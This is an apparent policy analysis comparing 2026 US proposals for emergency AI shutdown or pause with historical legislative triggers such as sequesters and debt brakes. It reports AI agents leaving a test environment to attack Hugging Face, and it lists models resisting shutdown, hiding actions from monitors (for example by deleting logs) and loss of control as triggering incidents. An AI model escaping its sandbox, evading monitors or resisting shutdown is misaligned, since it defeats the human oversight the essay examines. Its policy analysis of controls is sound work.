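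Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive in January. "It can be done in a lame duck session," he said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends on January 3, Lieu will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a Democratic House.

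The FRONTIER Act is stalled over whether it should override state AI laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and there was no bill text yet. Lieu also opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling. An emergency power in a larger bill can therefore fail because of a dispute over another part of the bill.

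The same day, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs also announced a plan for a SAFE AI Act, backed by two Democrats and a Republican, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz had drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

### Who could stop a model, and for how long

The table compares the four proposals with the most specific shutdown or pause terms. Anthropic has shared its draft, the AEGIS Act, with lawmakers.

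| Proposal | Condition | Who decides | Action | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A serious incident has occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | May order anything from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July text) | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | May suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Federal district court in Washington, D.C., normally only after a final order |
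| AEGIS Act (draft) | Similar, if the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | May suspend a model | A judge decides from the start |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | No decision needed to start the pause | Development stops until a regulator has rules and a review process | Absent from the sponsors' summary |

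The first three are standby powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) provides that once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary "may order" a proportionate response. Four kinds of event count:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
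- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill imposes one firm duty on the Secretary, who must within 90 days require the covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. This duty doesn't depend on any incident, and it may be the most useful part of the bill, because an emergency order is useless if the company can't carry it out.

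The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) looks ahead to a risk and does not require that anything has happened yet. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Secretary can act first on a preliminary judgment, with a provisional order, and make the full finding later. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0:

1. By day 10, the developer may apply for a hearing.
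2. Within 30 days of the application, so by day 40 at the latest, the Secretary must rule on it.
3. On day 45, the provisional order lapses, unless a final order has already replaced it.
4. A final order issued on day 44 lapses on day 134, unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it for up to 90 more days.

Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts may block the provisional one only on constitutional grounds, so a developer could be shut down for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. But the suspension continues only if the Secretary issues the final order in time. If the developer applies on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to rule, only about five days remain to issue it. A Secretary who misses that deadline can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

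Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, so a suspension continues if the Secretary does nothing, whereas under the other bill inaction ends it. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary *may* suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but *shall* lift the suspension once the risk has passed or the developer has met the criteria in the order. The only automatic part of the emergency power therefore favors the developer. There are good reasons to protect a company from an endless shutdown, but the drafters could have made both steps mandatory.

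Anthropic's draft would make an emergency stop even harder. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these terms. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that US export controls forced the company to suspend access to its two most advanced models from June 12 until the end of the month. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would apparently have needed a judge to force the suspension. This doesn't make the safeguard a bad one, since any company in Anthropic's position, and anyone worried about officials using safety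 as a pretext, would have reason to want it.

### A pause that ends when a regulator exists

The bill from Sanders and Casar would pause the development of systems trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, without requiring an emergency first. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's and the same as the European Union's. The pause would last until a new federal regulator was running, with safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Unlike the other proposals, the bill sets a condition for ending a pause rather than for starting one.

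Under the FRONTIER Act, people who want a model stopped must persuade the Commerce Secretary, whereas the pause would require people who want development to continue to get a regulator set up. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to want the agency funded, staffed and quick to write its rules. In Colorado, by contrast, businesses spent the time before the state's AI law was due to take effect lobbying to weaken it.

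The weak point is how to decide when the regulator is ready. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, calls for "clear rules and model review processes" but does not say who would decide that these exist. A President who disliked the pause could appoint an agreeable head of the new department, who might adopt a short set of rules within weeks to end it. A Senate that liked the pause could refuse to confirm anyone. An empty AI department would keep the strictest policy in force, whereas the lack of members on Medicare's cost-cutting board left its supporters without a body to protect the policy.

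The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, but the indicator for this ban is much vaguer. One of the bill's definitions covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say that existing models already do this, and others will probably still deny it in ten years. Violations would carry up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", so developers would want to know who decides whether a system meets the definition.

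Another Sanders bill of 2026 would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions, including government approval of AI systems before release, according to Gizmodo. This requirement constrains Congress less than it seems to, because a Congress with the votes to pass those laws would also have the votes to repeal the moratorium without them.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a permanent permission requirement for large AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which is not yet a bill. AI companies valued at $1 billion or more could operate only if Congress granted them a charter, and every charter would need new approval after ten years. Granting a charter would require agreement from the same three bodies that must agree to change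 a law.

### Testing the bills against the breach

The Hugging Face breach is the obvious test for these proposals, because it gave them much of their momentum.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the breach. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI has said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary tests, since companies should be free to test a model's resistance to shutdown in the laboratory without the government switching the model off.

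A Secretary who wanted to act could still argue that the test was not red-teaming, which the bill defines as testing "in a controlled environment", because 700 agents had left the environment to attack another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that the evaluation was still running. The Secretary would have to win that argument before reaching the easier question of whether the agents had pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend.

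A second obstacle is that the act covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At least one of the models involved was unreleased and so had no customers. Another, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a 2026 model and can't have earned anything in 2025. If "technology" means a particular model, the act would exempt every new model while it is newest and least understood, until at least the January after its release. If it means a company's AI products in general, OpenAI easily qualifies.

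The Secretary could fix this part, because the bill requires yearly updates to its definitions of covered companies and systems. It doesn't provide for updates to the definition of an incident, so the testing exclusion would stay until Congress amended it. The bill was drafted before the incident that made it famous, which probably explains the gap. It was apparently written for a different kind of incident, in which a model misbehaves after release.

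The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better because it covers a developer's internal use of a model and its definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for tests. The definition specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

The size of the harm makes this case difficult. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far have not caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the bill's standard is risk, so the Secretary would not have to wait for such damage. On July 21, a reasonable Secretary could have decided either way. The Secretary could have reasoned that if OpenAI kept running these agents with the same controls, they might break into a hospital network or a power company next. The developer could have replied that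 the agents had taken part in one test, that OpenAI had since contained them, and that nothing catastrophic was impending.

The act would at least have required a report. It treats loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has occurred. If OpenAI first had enough evidence on July 20, its deadline would have been July 23, two days after it told the public. The Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for reporting.

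Anthropic's draft has much the same severity test but also requires Commerce to go to court. Commerce would have had to show a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, using evidence that OpenAI itself was still assembling. This draft seems the least likely of the three to have led to an order.

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would not depend on the breach. If the bill had been law in the spring, OpenAI would have needed an approved review process to continue developing models above the threshold. Whether it could still have tested its existing models would depend on what counts as development under the bill. A pause that covered only new training runs would have left hundreds of existing agents in the same sandbox.

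### The case for an official's judgment

A hard trigger for these emergencies is difficult to draft because it needs a suitable indicator. Suppose the Kill Switch Act required the government to shut down any system that hides an action from its monitors. A model might do this trivially, for instance by deleting a log file that it had filled with errors, and the government would then have to cut off a service that millions of people and some hospitals rely on. The bill's broad definition is workable only because the Secretary can review such a case and decide not to act.

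Narrowing the definition would bring back the risk of delay. If a shutdown followed automatically once 10 people had died, the trigger would be clear but much too late. It would also take time to establish that the model had caused the deaths.

An official can also choose a milder response than a shutdown. The bill has the Homeland Security Secretary consider measures ranging from slowing a system to replacing it with an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The automatic cuts of the 2013 sequester left little room for such judgment, and they put air traffic controllers on leave along with other federal employees.

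Companies discover most incidents themselves. If every discovery led to a shutdown, they would have good reason to monitor their models less closely, or to describe what they found in terms that fell outside the statute. An official with discretion can reward a company that reports early. These incentives are perhaps the strongest reason to avoid an automatic trigger here, because the government would depend on companies for nearly all its information.

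### The case against it

The main objection is that the official with the power to act may not want to use it. As of October, the Trump administration had rejected calls for more AI oversight, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to Trump's Commerce Secretary, and the Kill Switch Act would leave it to his Homeland Security Secretary. Even if Congress passed either law, there could be no order before 2029, regardless of what AI models did.

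A standby power still removes some of the obstacles. If an official favored the action only 20 percent of the time, a standby power would be used that often, compared with less than 1 percent for a new law and 49 percent for a hard trigger in the toy calculation for the Reservoir Act. Anthropic's version would be used less often than 20 percent of the time, because a judge would also have to agree.

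The other danger is that an official acts for the wrong reasons. The administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and four months later Washington forced the company to suspend its models. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a company that has quarreled with the government will worry about a law that lets a cabinet secretary switch off its main product. To limit abuse, the FRONTIER Act requires written findings, a hearing at which the Secretary carries the burden of proof, and expiry dates. It also forbids the President and every agency from using any other route to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

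That last clause has a drawback for people who want more intervention. The bill would create a power but give it only to the Commerce Secretary, so if the Secretary refused to act, no other official could step in on those grounds.

As a partial remedy, the FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to hire outside assessors. An assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule. Such a referral is a soft trigger attached to a standby power, and would make it harder for an official to claim ignorance of the risk.

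But the Secretary has no duty to answer the referral. The bill requires reports to Congress on the orders the Secretary issues and how they end, but not on requests the Secretary turns down. The Secretary could therefore refuse a request without anyone outside the department knowing. Congress could fix this with a small change that gives the Secretary, say, seven days to issue an order or send Congress written reasons for declining.

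A bolder change would automatically suspend a referred model for a short period unless the Secretary cancelled the suspension. The Secretary could still correct a mistake, but would have to do so openly. Much would then depend on the assessors, whom developers choose and pay. An assessor who had shut down a client's model might struggle to find another client, and the bill's rules on independence would have to be very strong to counter that pressure.

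### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

All these proposals would bind companies only under American law. Otto Barten, director of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed an international version in a 2024 TIME article, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*. Countries that signed his Conditional AI Safety Treaty, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control.

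Barten would have the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, judge how close is too close. He thought them better placed than the companies because they have the expertise and do not sell AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the idea, proposing that models above a compute threshold undergo audits of their capabilities, their security and their developers' governance, and that an international network of the institutes be able to pause development if the risks are unacceptable.

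As with the companies' if-then commitments, the appeal is that governments can sign now even if they disagree about whether dangerous AI is coming.

One objection is that the institutes belong to the governments they are supposed to restrain. In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of theirs. A government that wanted its companies to keep training could appoint someone more lenient to run the tests.

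The institutes might also honestly disagree, and the treaty would need a rule for that. Suppose that two institutes test a model independently. Each recognizes a truly dangerous model 70 percent of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe one 10 percent of the time:

| Rule for declaring a halt | Dangerous model halted | Safe model halted |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes must agree | 49% | 1% |
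| Either institute is enough | 91% | 19% |

Under the first rule, the treaty would miss about half of the dangerous models. Under the second, the Chinese institute could stop American training and the American institute could stop Chinese training, which neither government is likely to accept. The voting rule would determine much of the outcome in advance, as with the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran.

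Verification is another worry, because a country could continue training in secret while its rival stopped. Barten expects the great powers to check on each other once they have signed, since each would want to be sure the other was complying. They might well want to, but a secret program becomes easier to hide as training methods need less computation.

The halt would also miss some of the danger because it applies only to training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of models that already existed.

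Finally, the treaty needs its own policy window, and a larger one than any of the bills needs, because the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty. Even with that consent, a US official would have to order American companies to stop when the institutes called for it. If Congress provided only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend a model, a condition meant to bind the United States automatically would become a standby power that the Secretary could choose not to use.

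## Why some triggers held and others did not

The table compares sixteen triggers. At the federal level, a "new law" needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the President, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The table excludes the 2026 shutdown bills because Congress has not passed them.

| Trigger | Indicator | Who measures it | Who bears the cost | How long the action lasts | What an override takes | Outcome |
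|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended unemployment benefits, 1970 | State unemployment rates | Labor Department | Federal and state governments | 13 or 20 weeks per worker | New law | Still running, but often ends too soon |
| Gramm-Rudman targets, 1985 | Forecast deficit | OMB, from 1987 | Defense and unprotected programs | One year's funds | New law | Overridden twice, replaced in 1990 |
| US market halt, 1988 | Fall in a share index | Index company | Traders | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | Exchanges and the SEC | Held, with revisions |
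| Medicare doctors' fees, 1997 | Spending against a target | Medicare officials | Doctors | Until fees change again | New law | One cut, 17 overrides, repealed in 2015 |
| Swiss debt brake, 2003 | Spending against a ceiling | Finance officials | The whole budget | Every year | Parliament for deadlines, voters and cantons for the rule | Held, with two extensions |
| Medicare funding warning, 2003 | Projected share of general revenue | Medicare's trustees | Nobody | No direct action | One chamber's vote on its own rules | Repeated warnings, no reform |
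| State abortion bans, 2005–2022 | Supreme Court ruling | The Court, plus an official in seven states | Patients | Indefinitely | New state law, court ruling or popular vote | Twelve of thirteen took effect, some only briefly |
| German debt brake, 2009 | Structural deficit | Government, under court review | The whole budget | Every year | Bundestag majority in an emergency, two-thirds of both chambers for the rule | Held in 2023, loosened in 2025 |
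| Statutory PAYGO, 2010 | Cost of new tax and benefit laws | OMB | Medicare providers, farmers and others | One year | New law | Never took effect |
| Medicare cost board, 2010 | Projected spending per patient | Medicare's chief actuary | Health care providers | Depends on the proposal | Equal savings, or three-fifths of the Senate | Never fired, repealed in 2018 |
| Budget sequester, 2011 | No savings law by a deadline | Nobody needs to | Agencies, defense, Medicare providers | Years | New law | Took effect, later relaxed in part |
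| UN sanctions on Iran, 2015 | A government's notice | The government giving notice | Iran | Indefinitely | Council resolution without a veto | Failed in 2020, returned in 2025 |
| Chinese market halt, 2016 | Move in a share index | Index company | Traders | 15 minutes or the rest of the day | The regulator | Suspended after four days |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | What a model can do | Anthropic | Anthropic | Until safeguards are ready | Anthropic's own decision | Dropped in 2026 |
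| EU compute threshold, 2024 | Training operations | The developer | Large AI developers | Indefinitely | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | In force since 2025 |
| Colorado AI law, 2024 | A date | Nobody needs to | Businesses | Indefinitely | New state law | Postponed, then replaced |

A trigger can hold without achieving its purpose. Congress wanted the 2011 sequester to frighten both parties into a better deal, but the sequester took effect. Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, calls this kind of trigger a loud alarm, because it deliberately makes the law worse so that legislators will act to turn it off. The danger is that they don't act and the worse law stays in place. He thinks Congress would almost certainly have rejected the sequester if members had known it would take effect.

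### Six ways to fail

The failures differ in where they occur:

- Someone manipulates the indicator, as the Pentagon did in 1989 by moving a payday.
- The indicator lags behind events or loses track of them, as the insured unemployment rate did in Minnesota in 2020.
- Legislators redefine the indicator, as Congress did by keeping many laws off the PAYGO scorecards.
- Legislators override one firing and keep the rule, as Congress did with each "doc fix".
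- Legislators repeal the rule, as Congress did with Medicare's cost-cutting board.
- The responsible official declines to act, as President Obama did when Medicare's funding warnings required him to propose a law.

Obama had a legal argument for refusing. Kamin reports that his administration thought the requirement violated the Constitution's clause on presidential recommendations to Congress. Penner and Steuerle write that Congress could quietly drop its own part of the procedure because few people had noticed its creation.

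The easiest way for politicians to avoid a trigger is usually to change or manipulate its indicator, because they never have to vote on the action itself. If drafters prevent this, opponents may evade the trigger more openly. Nobody could manipulate the 2011 deadline, so Congress had to vote openly to raise the spending caps. Anthropic refused to adopt an easy definition of its higher safety levels and dropped its pledge instead. A better indicator may therefore only change how a trigger fails, although a public failure at least lets voters see who was responsible.

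### Clear indicators and scattered costs

An indicator that nobody can reasonably dispute may help a trigger hold, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The American market halt and the 2011 sequester both had such an indicator and held. Colorado's AI law also had one, a calendar date, but legislators replaced the law before anyone had enforced it. Switzerland's trigger has lasted even though officials have to estimate trend GDP, with a compensation account that corrects forecasting errors later.

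Penner and Steuerle recommend tying triggers to an indicator that is easy to forecast and does not fluctuate much. They blame much of the failure of the Gramm-Rudman targets on the deficit's volatility. Share prices are more volatile, yet the American rule that halts trading when they fall sharply has lasted since 1988. Their advice probably matters most when the triggered action lasts a year, since a false alarm that halts trading for 15 minutes does little harm.

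A second explanation is that triggers survive when the harm they cause is spread widely or falls on people with little influence. When the 2013 sequester's automatic cuts began delaying flights, Congress acted within a week to end the delays, but it did not restore money for Head Start, which serves poor families, until the following January.

However, the size of each person's loss may matter more than that person's influence. Penner and Steuerle cite the premium that most Medicare patients pay for Part B, which covers doctors' visits and other outpatient care. Officials reset the premium each year to cover 25 percent of average costs. This formula has applied in most years, even though older Americans pay the premium and vote in large numbers. Penner and Steuerle think it survived because increases are only a few percent a year and people can anticipate them. Medicare's formula for doctors'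 fees, by contrast, eventually called for a 27 percent cut.

The EU's compute threshold is the clearest case against the explanation based on costs. The duties it triggers started on time, even though they fall on a few large, rich companies. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which spread their costs over far more businesses, but it did so partly because the technical standards were late.

### When the bar to an override is high

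A trigger might also hold because an override needs many votes or the consent of many bodies. The German debt brake stopped a government that had an ordinary majority, and the Iran sanctions returned although two permanent members of the Security Council opposed them. The American market halt is the main case against this explanation. The exchanges need only the SEC's approval, not a legislature's, to change it, yet they have kept it for nearly 40 years.

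The legal requirement for canceling a trigger also doesn't explain why Congress treated its own triggers differently. Congress needed a new law to cancel either the sequester or the cuts to doctors' fees, but it canceled the fee cuts 17 times and left much of the sequester in place.

The political scientist George Tsebelis's theory of veto players helps explain why some triggers held and others did not. A veto player is any person or body whose agreement is needed for a change. Existing policy is generally harder to change when there are more veto players and when their goals differ more. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what should replace the sequester, but both wanted to protect doctors' fees.

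Kamin uses a related idea to describe the limits of triggers. Suppose that in a dry year the lower house of the Reservoir Act's invented state wants to cut irrigation by 5 percent, the upper house by 10 percent and the governor by 25 percent, and each wants a result as close as possible to its own figure. If the trigger cuts 20 percent, the governor will refuse a smaller cut and the two chambers will refuse a larger one, so the 20 percent cut stands. The range from 5 to 25 percent is the "gridlock zone", in which any change would leave at least one of the three worse off.

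Now suppose that the trigger cuts 40 percent. All three bodies want a smaller cut. The governor would accept anything above 10 percent, because 10 and 40 are equally far from 25. If the chambers offer 11 percent and refuse to go higher, the governor's best choice is to sign. The harsher trigger can therefore lead to a cut about half the size of the one under the milder trigger.

The governor could bargain harder, since the chambers dislike a 40 percent cut even more. The 1990 budget deal came out of similar negotiations, under the threat of cutting many programs by a third. But a trigger outside the gridlock zone only starts a negotiation, and its designers cannot know who will win. Penner and Steuerle would limit the size of the automatic action. For instance, a law could cap a triggered tax increase at 0.5 percent of GDP.

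### Groups that defend a trigger

The fourth explanation is that a trigger holds when somebody gains from it and fights for it. House Republicans fought for the sequester in 2013, when many preferred it to any replacement that raised taxes, but nobody defended the formula for doctors' fees. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, which makes a law harder to change by altering the voting rules, from functional entrenchment, in which the law builds the support that protects it. Social Security is an example of functional entrenchment, because tens of millions of people depend on its payments.

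Most triggers gain little support before they fire. Medicare's cost-cutting board had produced no savings when Congress repealed it, so nobody stood to lose anything from the repeal. A trigger that pays people, like the one for extended unemployment benefits, should attract supporters more easily, but only among those who are out of work when it is under threat.

Missouri's abortion ban is a case against this explanation. Its supporters controlled the legislature and the offices that certified and enforced it, but opponents bypassed the legislature and defeated them in a popular vote in 2024. Defenders therefore need power wherever a challenge is likely. The American market halt has hardly any organized defenders, but has needed few because it does so little harm.

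Of the four explanations, a defender combined with a high bar accounts for most of the cases. A burdensome trigger usually lasts while someone who can block its repeal prefers it to the available alternatives. A trigger that is brief or imposes little burden can last without such a defender. This fits the table reasonably well, but anyone free to combine explanations across sixteen cases will find something that fits.

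### Plans that look worse when the time comes

Legislators may abandon a plan even if their goals stay the same. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the best plan today may not be the best choice later, because people act in the meantime on what they expect the government to do. Economists call this time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain where a government does not want houses. It could announce that it will never pay for levees there, but people expect that once enough houses are there, protecting them will be worth the cost. They build the houses, and the government builds the levees. The government would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind. The committee for the Nobel Prize (2004), which the two economists shared, describes similar problems in setting taxes and monetary policy.

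Congress is more likely to cancel an automatic budget cut when agencies expect it to. In 1989 most agencies ignored the provisional sequester because they expected Congress to undo it. An agency that has not prepared for a cut suffers more when the cut arrives, which gives Congress a stronger reason to cancel it.

Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules that are slow to change. They suggested that Congress might legislate tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could change a rule to deal with an immediate problem. But a delay can also give opponents time to organize, as it did before Colorado's AI law took effect. A trigger could instead start immediately and make only later loosening wait two years. Congress could then not cancel an October sequester in time unless it first repealed the waiting period.

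### Laws that adjust to surprises

Kamin thinks triggers are weak at forcing legislators to do what they no longer want to do. He is more optimistic about using them to update a law when legislators would accept the update but fail to pass it because their agenda is full, negotiations break down, or one body holds out. This failure leads to what he calls policy drift, in which a law stays the same while conditions change, so that it no longer does what most people want.

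Kamin's main example is Social Security. Congress reformed the program in 1983 and expected it to remain solvent for at least 75 years. By 2016 the trustees projected that its trust fund would run out in 2034, and Congress had done almost nothing about it. Kamin would have taxes and benefits adjust automatically as the projections change, which would spread the cost over more generations. Penner and Steuerle point out that Sweden, Germany, Canada, Italy and Japan each added triggers to their public pension systems after a fundamental reform. They think this is probably the most important lesson for drafters, because the trigger then only has to protect an agreement that legislators have already reached.

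The economic stimulus of 2009 is another of Kamin's examples. President Obama's advisers expected that Congress would approve more money if the economy turned out worse than forecast. One of them, Jared Bernstein, compared this to asking a barber to cut a little more. The economy did turn out worse, but Congress did not respond, which surprised the advisers. A law that automatically raised spending as unemployment rose would not have needed a second vote.

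Formulas can handle only some kinds of surprise. A carbon tax could rise automatically if people burned more fuel than expected. But if scientists found that the climate was more sensitive to carbon dioxide than they had thought, somebody would have to judge the research and decide what it meant for the tax. Kamin would leave such decisions to Congress or an agency, perhaps with a procedure that speeds up the vote.

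His distinction explains some of the differences in the table. Extended unemployment benefits update a policy that legislators broadly support, and Congress has kept them for more than 50 years. The Gramm-Rudman targets were meant to force later members of Congress to make cuts they did not want. The Swiss debt brake did some of both, adjusting spending to the business cycle and keeping Parliament from spending windfalls.

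### Binding later majorities

Critics object that triggers let a past majority overrule the current one. Voters elect a legislature to deal with present problems but may find that an earlier one has already decided what will happen.

The usual reply is that a legislature can still repeal the trigger. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) makes this point about the Gramm-Rudman law, which it calls "pseudo-entrenchment". A later Congress could raise the deficit limits by ordinary law, and did.

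True entrenchment would need a rule that also protects itself from repeal. In their example, a law bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A simple majority could first repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban, so the requirement must also apply to its own repeal. The U.S. Senate protects its 60-vote rule for ending debate in a similar way, although majorities got around it for nominations in 2013 and 2017 by voting to reinterpret the rule.

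American courts do not let ordinary statutes bind later legislatures, and Posner and Vermeule acknowledge that almost all other scholars agree with the courts. Congress came close to trying to bind its successors when it created a special procedure for repealing Medicare's cost-cutting board, but Congress later abolished the board with an ordinary law.

Posner and Vermeule would let legislatures entrench laws. They argue that, among other benefits, a government could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that a simple majority could not cancel the debt. Michael Klarman objects to entrenchment on the grounds that present majorities should rule themselves. Posner and Vermeule reply that every legislature limits its successors. If a legislature replaces a park's concrete paths with gravel, for example, a later majority that wants to cycle there must pay to repave them, but few people would call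 the original decision undemocratic.

The comparison shows that burdening the future is normal, but it does not fully answer Klarman. He distinguishes laws that unavoidably affect the future from laws meant to control it. Gravel may have other uses, but the two-thirds clause exists only to stop a later majority from doing what it wants. That later majority may also know more than the earlier one did. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge this drawback and think it has to be weighed against the benefits in each case.

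Legislators can still repeal an ordinary trigger, which is a fairly strong reply to the objection that triggers bind the future. But repeal requires several bodies to agree, and Kamin accepts that a minority in control of one of them could protect a trigger. He expects a trigger to serve the majority more often than not, because enacting one usually takes a broad coalition. He adds that doing nothing also binds the future, since the old policy then continues under conditions nobody chose.

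Kamin is right that no neutral starting point exists, but a coalition that was broad 20 years ago may have little support today. The democratic objection is much stronger against a constitutional rule. In 2021, German voters could change their government but not its borrowing limit. Making a trigger easier to repeal helps its supporters answer this objection, but it also limits what the trigger can do.

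An expiry date is one compromise. Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if nobody acts, but that this difference matters a great deal because passing laws is so difficult. If a trigger expires after ten years, its supporters have to win a new vote to keep it. The procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran had such a limit.

### Triggers that nobody hears about

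The table probably makes triggers look worse than they are, because a trigger that works smoothly rarely makes the news. Kamin notes that the United States adjusts most of its income tax thresholds for inflation every year, and hardly anyone thinks of this as a trigger. Part B premiums also get little attention, except in years when they rise sharply.

Uneven coverage can make triggers seem to fail more often than they do. Suppose that legislatures have enacted 100 triggers, of which 80 held and 20 failed. If journalists and scholars write about half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will hear of 10 failures and 4 successes. They will conclude that about 70 percent of triggers fail, although the true figure is 20 percent.

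Another bias comes from the reasons legislators choose triggers. Congress wrote the Gramm-Rudman targets and the 2011 sequester because it could not agree on which taxes to raise or which programs to cut. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar 2019) describes a similar proposal from the 2017 tax bill debate, when some lawmakers wanted certain tax cuts to shrink automatically if the economy did not grow enough. Triggers like these start with weak support, so when one fails, the cause may be the lack of agreement rather than the trigger itself.

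Kamin suspects that the opposite may also happen, with legislators adopting triggers most readily where they already agree, because they can then more easily settle what each new situation requires. Both could be true of different kinds of trigger, since inflation adjustments tend to come from agreement and harsh budget penalties from deadlock. If so, much of the difference in their survival would exist even if they were equally well designed. Comparing how a single trigger fared with different groups, such as air travelers and hospitals under the 2011 sequester, avoids part of this problem.
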